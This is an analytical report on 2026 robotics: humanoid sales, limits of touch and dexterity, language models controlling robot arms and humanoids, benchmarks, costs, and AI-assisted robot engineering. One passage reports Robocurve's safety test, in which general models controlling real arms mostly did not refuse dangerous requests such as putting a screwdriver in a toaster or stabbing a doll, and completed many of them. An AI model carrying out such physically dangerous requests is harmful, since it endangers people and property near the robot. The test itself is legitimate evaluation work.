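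TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports a very different estimate from another research firm, Smart Analytics Global. It estimates that over 70% of shipments in the same months were for industrial and commercial use, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two firms may simply classify uses differently. For example, companies in China rent out many of AgiBot's smaller robots for performances, which are arguably both commercial use and entertainment.

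A third estimate, from IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), is closer to Counterpoint's. It puts more than 85% of humanoids deployed in 2025 in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint's non-industrial share for early 2026 is about 82% if all its service and guidance robots are included. These figures suggest that factory and warehouse use is growing from a small base, and that shipments are a poor measure of how much human labour the robots replace.

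Even sales to industry don't necessarily reflect ordinary demand. Many of the Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, which wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune (2026). Robots bought to collect data may eventually help to make useful robots, but their sales don't yet show that the technology works.

### Brooks's argument about touch

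In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that more of the current training data won't make humanoids dexterous. He points out that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and writing after engineers had prepared the signal to suit human senses or language.

Speech software usually cuts sound into short frames and separates the frequencies before learning from it, using methods that engineers developed to keep speech understandable over telephone networks. Image software used networks whose structure was inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models divide text into tokens. People have long known how to store and transmit speech, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record a touch and play it back to someone else.

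Touch also carries a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from the laboratory of Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in her muscles.

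Almost none of this information reaches today's robots. Brooks notes that Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids mainly on video of people at work, and that people who teleoperate robots usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. He also suspects that the robots are learning the wrong thing, because most policies turn the latest sensor readings directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

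Brooks knows the field well, but he has a stake in it because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. His history of machine learning also partly supports the other side. He acknowledges that nearly everyone, including him, expected a machine to need experience of the physical world before it could use language well. Language models learned to do so without it, so experts may also be wrong about how much touch a robot needs.

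### Can cameras replace touch?

One reader of the essay answered that a person who loses a sense will struggle with skills that depended on it, but that a machine can learn the same task from different inputs, perhaps infrared, ultrasound or motion sensors. Brooks replied that he accepted those solutions but objected to the plan to rely on ordinary colour cameras alone.

Physical Intelligence's results are evidence against even this narrower claim. Its robots have no force sensors, but they have wrist cameras close to the fingers. Holson told Scientific American that such a camera can see the rubber on the fingers deform as the robot grips something, or a knife bend as it presses on bread, and that the model can infer the force from this. Brooks had cited Holson's challenges to show how far robots were from human dexterity, and Holson now says he wildly underestimated what cameras and simple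 grippers could do.

The same experiments suggest that control software currently limits robots more than sensors do. The company trained a standard vision-language model on the challenge data, without any earlier robot training. With the same kind of robot and the same cameras, the model completed none of the tasks. The 52% success rate therefore depended on better training, as did Figure's improvement from 8% to 56%.

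Teleoperation also suggests that software is holding robots back. To record a demonstration, a person has to complete the task using the robot's own cameras and grippers, usually without a sense of touch. If a person can do this dependably, the hardware is good enough for that task and the software needs to improve. In the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, AgiBot's Xinrui Bi likewise says robots can't yet run fully on their own at scale because there isn't enough data.

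Hardware was sometimes the limit. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a metal tool. Some tasks also require touch because cameras can't see the objects being handled. Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, recognizing several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but still can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand.

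Figure has moved towards touch sensing since Brooks criticized its reliance on video. Its latest humanoid has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. Cameras and better software will probably be enough for many household jobs, including most folding and tidying, but a robot that can replace a person at every manual task will need to work by feel.

### The danger of falling

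Brooks also argues that walking humanoids are unsafe to stand near. A person's legs store energy in springy tendons, whereas most humanoids have stiff legs and stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each wobble. If a correction fails, the fast-moving legs can hit anyone nearby. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

Small humanoids seem safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the mass. Its centre of mass also falls twice as far, so a fall releases 16 times the energy. Figure's current humanoid weighs 61 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases about 540 joules, compared with 34 for a half-size copy, and the motors can add more.

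Companies can avoid this by keeping people away from the robot, as they do with many factory machines. A reader who appeared to work for Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, told Brooks that this was already accepted practice and that 24 months was a conservative estimate of when a robot could safely work beside people in industry. Until then, a walking robot has to work in its own area, which removes much of the reason for giving it a human shape.

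Wheels are a simpler solution than legs. Holson favours a wheeled base with arms and a head, because a legged humanoid that loses power falls over. Reflex's robot has a wheeled pedestal, and Galbot sells a wheeled model for heavy loads. Brooks expects most future "humanoids" to have wheels, and many to have simple grippers instead of five-fingered hands.

### One breakthrough or many tools

Walking also remains unreliable for robots that do have legs. A reporter for Quanta Magazine (2026) asked whether two of the best-known humanoids, Agility's Digit and Boston Dynamics' Atlas, could handle any stairs or doorway, both of which robots had struggled with a decade earlier. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved either.

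Hurst and Hans Peter Brondmo, who led Alphabet's Everyday Robots project, expect useful robots to come from well-engineered combinations of tools rather than a single breakthrough. For example, a learned model might recognize objects and choose a grasp, while conventional software keeps the robot balanced and a separate safety system stops it when someone comes near. Engineers can then improve one part without replacing the rest.

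The robots already in paid work mostly fit this description. Vulcan combines a capable arm with storage designed for it and people who handle the exceptions. Ultra uses a general model, but it also breaks the job into subtasks and has remote staff to correct mistakes. If Hurst and Brondmo are right, the four fields can combine without the sudden advance that premise 5 predicts, because engineers still have to make each combination reliable for each kind of work.

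The best evidence against them is that general pretraining has begun to reduce this effort. Figure says its latest model learns a skill from half as much task-specific data as a comparable skill needed before. If the amount keeps halving, engineers could eventually move a robot to a new job with very little preparation. But so far, the robots that handle objects with 99% reliability do narrow jobs such as folding towels or unloading boxes, and those that can work in an unfamiliar home still fail almost half the time.

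## General language models controlling robots in 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI expected general language models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 to play a supporting part in robotics by working out what a robot should do, much as the language model did in SayCan, while specialised policies produced the movements. By September, people were using a general model to produce the movements as well, on tasks that almost certainly weren't in its training data. This is the closest so far to the sudden combination Jang predicted, because robotics gained from a model that OpenAI had promoted mainly for coding and using computers.

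### How a chat model moves an arm

A language model produces text, so it needs a harness to move anything. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to send commands. Robocurve, a company that tests robots independently, connects general models to a pair of arms that cost $2,999 each. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes the connection as camera images in and arm positions out. One cycle of such a system goes roughly like this:

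1. Cameras photograph the table, and the harness sends the images and the instruction to the model, which runs in a data centre.
2. The model writes a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format that might tell the gripper to move to a point five centimetres above the cup.
3. Conventional software calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there and drives the motors.
4. The cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

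The model can instead write a short program that reads the sensors and sends commands by itself. The program reacts in milliseconds, but only in ways the model coded in advance.

Direct control is slow because the model has to process images and generate text before every command. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, found that a typical turn with one or two images took 5 to 15 seconds, or 15 to 60 seconds when recent Claude models reasoned at length first. An arm bolted to a table can wait between commands, but a four-legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second to stay upright. The models could supply only 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which was 200 to 400 times too slow, so the team had to pause the simulation while the models worked.

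In one of Robocurve's tests, GPT-6 Astra typically made 15 calls and 154 small movements in 107 seconds, or about ten movements per seven-second call. π0 computes 50 movements in under a tenth of a second, partly because it is far smaller. Outside estimates for a model like Astra reach trillions of parameters.

### Anthropic's tests in July

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies on several simulated robots. The arm tasks came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received new images and the gripper's force-sensor readings, but never the objects' coordinates.

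The best general model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of the 200 attempts (5.5%). Several models completed none. The newsletter Understanding Robots compares these results with 86% for MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model.

However, MolmoAct was already familiar with these tasks. It failed all three new tasks that Berman and colleagues created in the same scenes. They also had general models supervise MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. With Mythos Preview supervising, the robot completed a significant share of the new tasks. On the familiar tasks, MolmoAct performed worse under every general model's supervision. Mythos Preview lowered its performance more than two older Claude models did because it kept overruling good suggestions.

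The general models seem to have struggled most with knowing exactly where things were. Adding depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects barely helped. The team then added a small red cross that a model could move around the gripper's camera image to check what lay under it and how far away it was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The gain came from the harness alone and was larger than the gap between the best and worst models without the tool.

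Legged robots were harder to control. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Several could write a program that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. When given a ready-made walking policy, the models only had to steer, and the better ones could navigate simple spaces.

The models also steered a real four-legged robot around an office. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin and classed it as safely to one side, but then steered the robot into it, and the robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. No model completed a full loop of the corridors, usually because it lost track of the robot's position.

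### GPT-6 Astra in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and showed three-dimensional models it had made of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. *Understanding Robots* says this apparent gain in spatial reasoning led people to try the model on robots. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave it a cheap arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge, which came out well after five rounds. Other people had the model slice cucumbers, solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation and drive a car around a car park.

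Robocurve's measurements are better evidence than videos, because people choose which videos to post. On a task that involved placing a block in a bowl, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time. Astra, which was only about three months newer, succeeded 95% of the time.

The jump from 5% to 95% may have come from Astra noticing when it has missed the block and trying again. A small gain per step, multiplied over the whole task, seems a less likely explanation. If the task has five steps that all have to go right, a 5% success rate means each step works 55% of the time, and a 95% rate means each works 99% of the time. Failures per step would therefore have fallen about 45-fold.

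Astra's lead was much smaller on other tasks. In mid-September, Robocurve asked three models to do five dangerous things, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, to test whether they would refuse. They mostly didn't refuse, so the results also show how often they completed the tasks they attempted.

| Model | Completed | Attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2, a specialised model | 6 | 71 | 8% |
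| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | 80 | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 97 | 62% |

Astra outperformed Fable 5.1 by 19 percentage points, a margin that luck would rarely produce, compared with a difference of 90 points for the block and the bowl. Both models used the same kind of connection to the same arms. The comparison isn't exact, because Fable 5.1 refused every request to stab a doll and so attempted only four of the five tasks.

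Astra was not the first general model to compete with a specialised one. Y Combinator's profile *Robocurve*, which includes the founders' launch announcement, reports that Fable 5 could already do simple tasks with the same type of arm and sometimes outperformed MolmoAct2. In August, according to Understanding Robots, Claude Opus 5 put a block in a bowl after dealing with the paper that covered it. This took seven minutes, whereas a specialised model needed seven seconds.

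Precision remained a serious weakness. On a task that required a tight puzzle fit, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

### First place on RoboDojo

Astra also briefly led the simulation ranking of RoboDojo, a benchmark from researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua and elsewhere. It finished ahead of specialised models including π0.5 and MolmoAct2. *RoboDojo* (2026) evaluated 30 robot policies, in simulation and on real machines that other developers can use remotely.

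A later article in Understanding Robots shows how much this result depended on the choice of tasks. Some of the 42 simulated tasks require precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Others need only easy movements but require some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra did very well on the knowledge tasks and struggled with the precise ones, while the best specialised models did the reverse.

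The mix of tasks in a benchmark can determine which model ranks first. Suppose a general model scores 90% on knowledge tasks and 10% on precise ones, while a specialised model scores 30% and 60%. If 20 of the 42 tasks test knowledge, the general model wins by 48% to 46%. If one of those 20 is replaced with a precise task, the specialised model wins narrowly. These scores are invented, but Understanding Robots says the real ranking might have been reversed by a couple more tasks of the kind the leading model does badly. RoboDojo has since separated systems like Astra from specialised models on its simulation leaderboard.

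Astra also may not have been compared with the best models available. Most American models on the leaderboard come from organisations that publish their models, such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. Physical Intelligence's entry, π0.5, dates from 2025. Generalist's GEN-1.5 and the models from Figure and 1X aren't on the leaderboard, so nobody outside those companies knows whether Astra would beat them.

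### Why robot benchmarks are small

RoboDojo is large for a robotics benchmark. Its real-world part has 18 tasks, while Robocurve's main benchmark had six this autumn. A language benchmark can run hundreds of questions at once, but a person usually has to put the objects back after each robot trial, and the robot may break or overheat. Overheating ended 25 of the 300 trials in Robocurve's test of dangerous requests. Pantograph, a start-up, took a day and a half to put Astra and Fable 5.1 through 160 trials using six robots.

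This makes high reliability very hard to measure. To tell a model that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time, a tester needs about 280 attempts with each. At Pantograph's pace, those 560 attempts would take more than five days for a single task. Current tests can therefore detect a jump from 5% to 95%, but not what Karpathy would call the next nine of reliability.

Testing in simulation is faster than testing on real robots, but it is least realistic for the delicate tasks where general models do worst. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that few robot leaderboards are kept up to date. PolaRiS, for example, predicts real performance well, but its results cover only the models chosen for its original paper. Few tests can therefore show how robots have improved over time.

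Good performance on one task may also be a poor guide to performance on related tasks. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres. The robots couldn't stop as a person would, so they ran into a barrier, and one caught fire.

### A simulated humanoid in November

The broadest comparison of general models came on 25 November from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes how nine models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save instructions for itself, and then ten scored attempts in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

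OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The scores include partial credit.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk through a warehouse around packages | All nine models got full marks |
| Toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on all three |
| Put a box on a shelf | Some successes, all by pressing the box between the palms |
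| Load a dishwasher | Five dishes in the rack after 90 attempts by the nine models |
| Load a washing machine | No laundry in the machine |

GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. If it succeeded in all 40 attempts at the warehouse, piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts (35%) at the other six tasks.

Grasping was the persistent problem. A model can steer a robot to a washing machine, and can presumably explain how the machine works, but closing three fingers around a sock takes many small adjustments as the sock changes shape. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though Artificial Analysis had told them it was fragile.

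The practice runs probably helped, although Berman and colleagues found limits to this kind of learning. They asked models to plan a whole walk from a map, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well on an easy course after a single practice run, but it never succeeded on a longer course, even after 20 practice runs. The models seemed to be learning one sequence of commands rather than how to plan.

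### The same model with a different harness

Robocurve also tried to speed Astra up without changing the model. It used OpenAI's Codex, a coding system, to write new control tools that let Astra adjust the speed of a movement and send several commands without waiting for another response each time. Robocurve tested Astra with and without the new tools on standing three bottles upright with real robot arms, using the same limit on calls to the model.

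| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average computing cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The test was small, but if the controls made no difference, all five failures would fall on one side by chance only about 3% of the time. Including failed attempts, the cost per success fell from about $329 to about $13. Robocurve has also scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 97% with one harness and 66% with another, so the second produced about 11 times as many failures.

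Why would the cost fall 13-fold when the time fell only fourfold? One possible reason is that a harness often sends the model all the earlier images again with each new one, as Anthropic's did. If each call adds k tokens and the model makes n calls, it reads

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input, according to the programmer Simon Willison. At 1,500 tokens per image, a task with 100 calls would cost about $76 in input alone, and one with 10 calls would cost 83 cents. Discounts for repeated input would reduce both figures, but cutting the number of calls would still save more than its share.

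Sending a robot several commands at once makes it slower to react, as does π0's method of producing movements in chunks. The delay is harmless when the robot is handling bottles on a table but dangerous when it is near a child.

Even with the better controls, using Astra to stand up three bottles still cost roughly 450 times as much as paying a person to do it. Astra used about $190 worth of computing power an hour. A person paid $20 an hour could do the task in perhaps five seconds, at a cost of about three cents.

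The choice of harness can affect results this much outside robotics too. Willison notes that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the second harness lets the model reuse earlier reasoning instead of starting over at each request. The second harness was also cheaper.

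The models themselves have nevertheless improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis gave all nine models the same robot and tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71, up from 46.1 for the original GPT-6 Astra. Improvements in the harness and the model also seem to reinforce each other, because an AI coding system produced the modified controls, and those controls only help a model that can plan several movements ahead.

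### Does the ability double every two months?

The Economist has stated that the ability of general language models to control robots doubles every two months. If so, it would be growing much faster than most trends in AI, and robots controlled this way might soon be useful. But a doubling time depends on what is measured, and robotics has no agreed measure. Understanding Robots notes that the field has no equivalent of the indices that combine many tests of language models, or of the estimates of how long a task such models can complete.

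The published results imply very different rates.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve, block in bowl | Claude Fable 5: 5% | GPT-6 Astra: 95% | About three weeks |
| Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's models | Claude Fable 5.1: 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 57.5 | Under three months |
| Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's models | GPT-6 Astra: 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 71.0 | Under four and a half months |
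| Anthropic's combined robot score | Claude Opus 4: 0.115 | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.389 | About six months |

Two months lies within this range, but these figures can't confirm it. Each row compares only two models, and all four measures have a maximum, so they can't keep doubling. A success rate of 95%, for example, can't double at all. A better measure might be the cost of a completed task or the number of attempts between failures, if someone tracked it on the same tasks for at least a year.

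Earlier results show improvement, but not a smooth trend. In late 2025, Andon Labs asked language models to run a robot vacuum cleaner that had to help deliver butter in an office. The models only had to choose from simple commands, such as moving forward or turning. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%. Anthropic's navigation tests show two clear jumps, from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 and from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview, with little overall change in between. Berman and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason rarely helped. The gains between generations came from other abilities, such as better vision.

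The jump in September looks large, but several rivals had caught up with the original Astra by November. In the humanoid test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models scored about 46, compared with Astra's 46.1. If one company had found a trick that worked only for its own model, the others would probably not have matched it within three months.

### One large model or two

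Researchers disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that a single large model could well become good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will replace specialised models, because it is slow and reacts badly to sudden changes. Haoxiang You of Yale said Astra wasn't very useful yet but had shocked people in the field.

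If Zhang is right, improvements could reach robots very quickly. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, describes a hypothetical general model in the cloud that operates many kinds of machine without new sensors, motors or onboard processors. A factory arm bought years ago could gain new skills on the day a company released a new model. Robots' capabilities would increase suddenly, and perhaps their usefulness would too. At least those machines whose hands were already good enough would not have to wait for new hardware.

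That last condition excludes many jobs, and so does the need for a fast connection. Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small local model in case the internet failed. The most likely arrangement for now is a general model supervising a specialised one that can react in milliseconds. The general model would have to leave the specialised one alone when it didn't need help, and in July even the strongest model Anthropic tested often failed to do this.

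## AI systems that help engineer robots

A general model too slow to control a robot's hand could still do the work of the engineers who build and program robots. Many people who expect rapid progress assume it will, so they think capable robots will follow within a few years once AI can do most knowledge work. This is a strong form of premise 4, that each advance speeds up the others. Much of robotics is knowledge work, such as writing code, designing parts and deciding what to test next, but engineers also have to build machines and try them out.

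### Project Fetch

In August 2025, eight Anthropic staff who were not robotics experts spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The company randomly assigned four of them to work with Claude and four to work without it (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025).

The eight tasks got harder as the day went on. The teams first drove the robot with its ordinary controller. They then connected their laptops to its camera and laser sensor, wrote a program to steer it, and used that program to bring back the ball. Finally, they tried to make the robot track its own position, detect the ball and fetch it without human control.

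The Claude team completed seven tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Once that team had a video connection, it wrote its steering program and tracked the robot's position faster than the Claude team did. The Claude team's steering program was easier to use, though, because it showed live video. The Claude team also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

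With only one team on each side, the Claude team would have finished ahead about half the time even if Claude had made no difference. One unusually good programmer could also explain a twofold gap. Anthropic acknowledges the small sample and adds that all the volunteers used Claude every day, so losing it may have slowed the other team. But the organisers' hint probably made the gap smaller.

The second phase of *Project Fetch* is more convincing. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the software tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Ten months earlier, Anthropic's best model could not connect to the robot without help.

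| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| The same four plus detecting the ball | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The model's times are averages of three similar trials, and luck is very unlikely to explain a 19-fold difference. But the robot dog could already walk, so none of the tasks required the model to control the robot's joints. Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball but could not correct its pushes well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to do this, so the robot was capable of it.

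### Writing rewards

AI can also help train the policies that control a robot's joints. For reinforcement learning, engineers have to write a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behavior. Rewarding only complete success often fails because an untrained robot almost never succeeds by accident. Engineers therefore add partial rewards, such as points for moving a finger closer to an object, and adjust them by trial and error.

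Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed this job to GPT-4. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can observe and do.
2. It writes 16 reward functions, and the software trains a policy in simulation with each one.
3. The software keeps the best reward function and summarizes how each part of the reward changed during training.
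4. The model uses the summary to write 16 new versions.

One reward for turning an object in a robot hand took roughly this form:

reward = 0.5 × correct rotation + 0.3 × closeness of fingertips − 0.2 × penalty for spinning too fast.

The team ran five rounds and restarted from scratch five times, for a total of 400 training runs per task. GPT-4's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. With extra training in stages, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

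*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Eureka that keeps a tree of all the reward functions it has tried and can return to a promising earlier branch or combine ideas from several. The paper compared the two methods on seven simulated tasks, allowing each method 80 reward functions. On the paper's scale, 1 is the result of using an expert's reward function and 0 is the result of rewarding only the final measure of success.

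| Method | Average of seven tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka with GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | About 0.8 |
| Eureka with GPT-4o | 2.00 | About 1.2 |
| RF-Agent with GPT-4o | 2.68 | About 1.3 |

The second column shows that the headline scores depend heavily on one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm. On that task, the expert's reward was barely better than the simple one, so RF-Agent's result counts as more than ten times the expert's. Without it, RF-Agent beats Eureka by only about a tenth. The larger language model helped Eureka more than the better search did, which supports premise 4.

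These methods save engineers' time but not training time, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Training time matters less in simulation, but 400 one-hour training runs on a single real robot would take more than two weeks without a break.

### Running experiments on real robots

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents (language models that write and run programs by themselves) improved policies on real robot arms. A person first had to help the agents set up each task. The agents used a few minutes of successful and failed examples to write software that could recognize success, and they wrote routines to put the objects back. After that, they read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robots and studied the results without help.

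The agents developed policies that succeeded 99% of the time at tasks such as putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, but the robot could try up to eight times. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate on each would be enough to reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a useful robot should be able to recover from mistakes.

All three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed with a real block. Friction and the robot's own movements varied in ways the simulator did not model.

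Adding robots sped up the work, but with diminishing returns. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, so finishing 2.5 times sooner took about 16 robot-hours instead of five. Each robot was idle for more of the time while the agents read one another's results, and the agents' use of language models grew faster than the number of robots.

Even so, a full development cycle on a real robot took an afternoon. Physical testing can be quick, at least when the task fits on a table, a failure breaks nothing and the robot can reset the scene itself.

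An agent could also save time by learning more from each test. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for five simulated tasks, then revise the programs twice after seeing the results. The models could use components that experts had written for the same tasks.

| Author of the program | First version | After two revisions |
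|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 41% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% |
| Human experts | | 82% |

Astra did very well at controlling robots directly but gained little from the feedback. Writing a plausible program and working out why it failed seem to be separate abilities.

More detailed feedback also helped. In one task, the robot had to hang up a wrench but kept missing. The agent repeatedly rewrote the final movement, but the mistake was in an earlier estimate of the position of the wrench's ring. When the feedback gave the result of each step instead of just the outcome, success on this task rose from 7% to 90%, and the average across all five tasks rose from 25% to 52%. Better diagnosis can therefore replace some testing, although Chen and colleagues did not try the programs on real robots.

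Automated agents don't always make better decisions than people. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that improves robot policies without an operator. In the one series of policies Yu measured, the system did not choose better versions than a person did.

### Designing the body

Language models have begun to design hardware as well. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked four models to design a small robot gorilla. They gave the models a picture, a choice of existing motors and examples of how to assemble them. They then used software to check, for instance, whether a screwdriver could reach each design's screws and whether its motors were strong enough.

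GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15 of the 23 checks, while the three older models' designs passed between four and six. The researchers tested only one design from each model, but the improvement is large. They relied on software checks because building every design would have cost too much. They corrected the remaining faults in Astra's design by hand, 3D-printed the gorilla and got it to perform behaviours it had learned in simulation.

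Arranging existing motors is much easier than inventing better ones. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robots with perfect control software would still be unable to do some human tasks. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, can carry only 4 kilograms. Robot hands also have far fewer touch sensors than human hands.

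The article looks at projects that the British research agency ARIA funds to address these weaknesses, including touch-sensitive skins, artificial muscles and replacements for gearboxes. AI could suggest new materials or where to put sensors. But its models would still need data from experiments, and a simulation can't fully show how a skin will hold up after a month of hard use. Inference Magazine expects that AI will reduce the need for prototypes but not eliminate it, so building and testing them will become the main constraint.

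### Why general AI might not need better hands

Optimists reply that AI could do most physical work with existing hardware. One reader of Inference Magazine pointed out that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours. An AI much more capable than people should be able to do the same without first spending years on robotics research.

A fuller version of this argument starts from a definition of general AI as a system that can do any job a person can do remotely. Such a system should be able to operate a crane or a robot arm, since people already operate both from a distance. It would also know enough engineering to see where a machine was failing and design a better one.

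Optimists add that AI could expand production without automating every job. Robots and factories depend on mining, construction and manufacturing, but not on waiters or nursery teachers. By one rough count of American job tasks, more than half the work in these industries either can be done without a body or would no longer be necessary. Another 6% is operating machines, and 8% is inspecting things or reading instruments. Only about a third requires movement and manual skill, and half of that third is in factories, where engineers can rearrange the work to suit a machine.

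Even the manual tasks may not need human-like hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a screwdriver if engineers can attach one to its arm. People who use simple two-part hooks in place of hands can farm and weld. On this view, a few per cent of the work remains difficult, mostly handling loose cables and fitting parts by feel where no camera can see. People could keep doing those tasks while engineers redesigned the equipment.

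This is a good answer to the claim that robots need hands like ours. It is weaker on reliability and endurance, because completing a task once under remote control shows only that the robot is physically capable of it. The task count also relies on judgements about what machines could do, and many of those machines do not exist yet. Construction, for example, would need arms tough enough to work in dirt and rain. Designing them may be ordinary engineering, but it would still take a lot of testing.

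### How much time could AI save?

Suppose a robot takes ten months to develop, with four months of design and coding and six of physical testing. If AI made the design and coding instantaneous, the project would still take six months, so development would be only about 1.67 times faster.

More generally, if AI makes design and coding s times faster and leaves a fraction r of the testing time, the whole project becomes

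1 / (0.4 / s + 0.6 × r)

times faster.

| Speed of design and coding | All the testing | Half the testing | A tenth of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 times faster | 1.6 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 |

Once design and coding are ten times faster, speeding them up further saves almost no time unless testing also gets faster. Opus 4.7's 19-fold advantage in Project Fetch would make this project only 1.6 times faster.

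A company can also shorten some tests by using more robots. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At one attempt a minute, that takes one robot 50 hours and ten robots five hours. Similarly, a company can record demonstrations faster by using more people. Endurance tests are harder to shorten this way. Testing a wire to Reflex's target of 20 million bends takes 23 days at ten bends a second, however many wires the company tests at once. AI might predict wear from a shorter test, but only after someone had worn out enough similar wires to show that the prediction was reliable.

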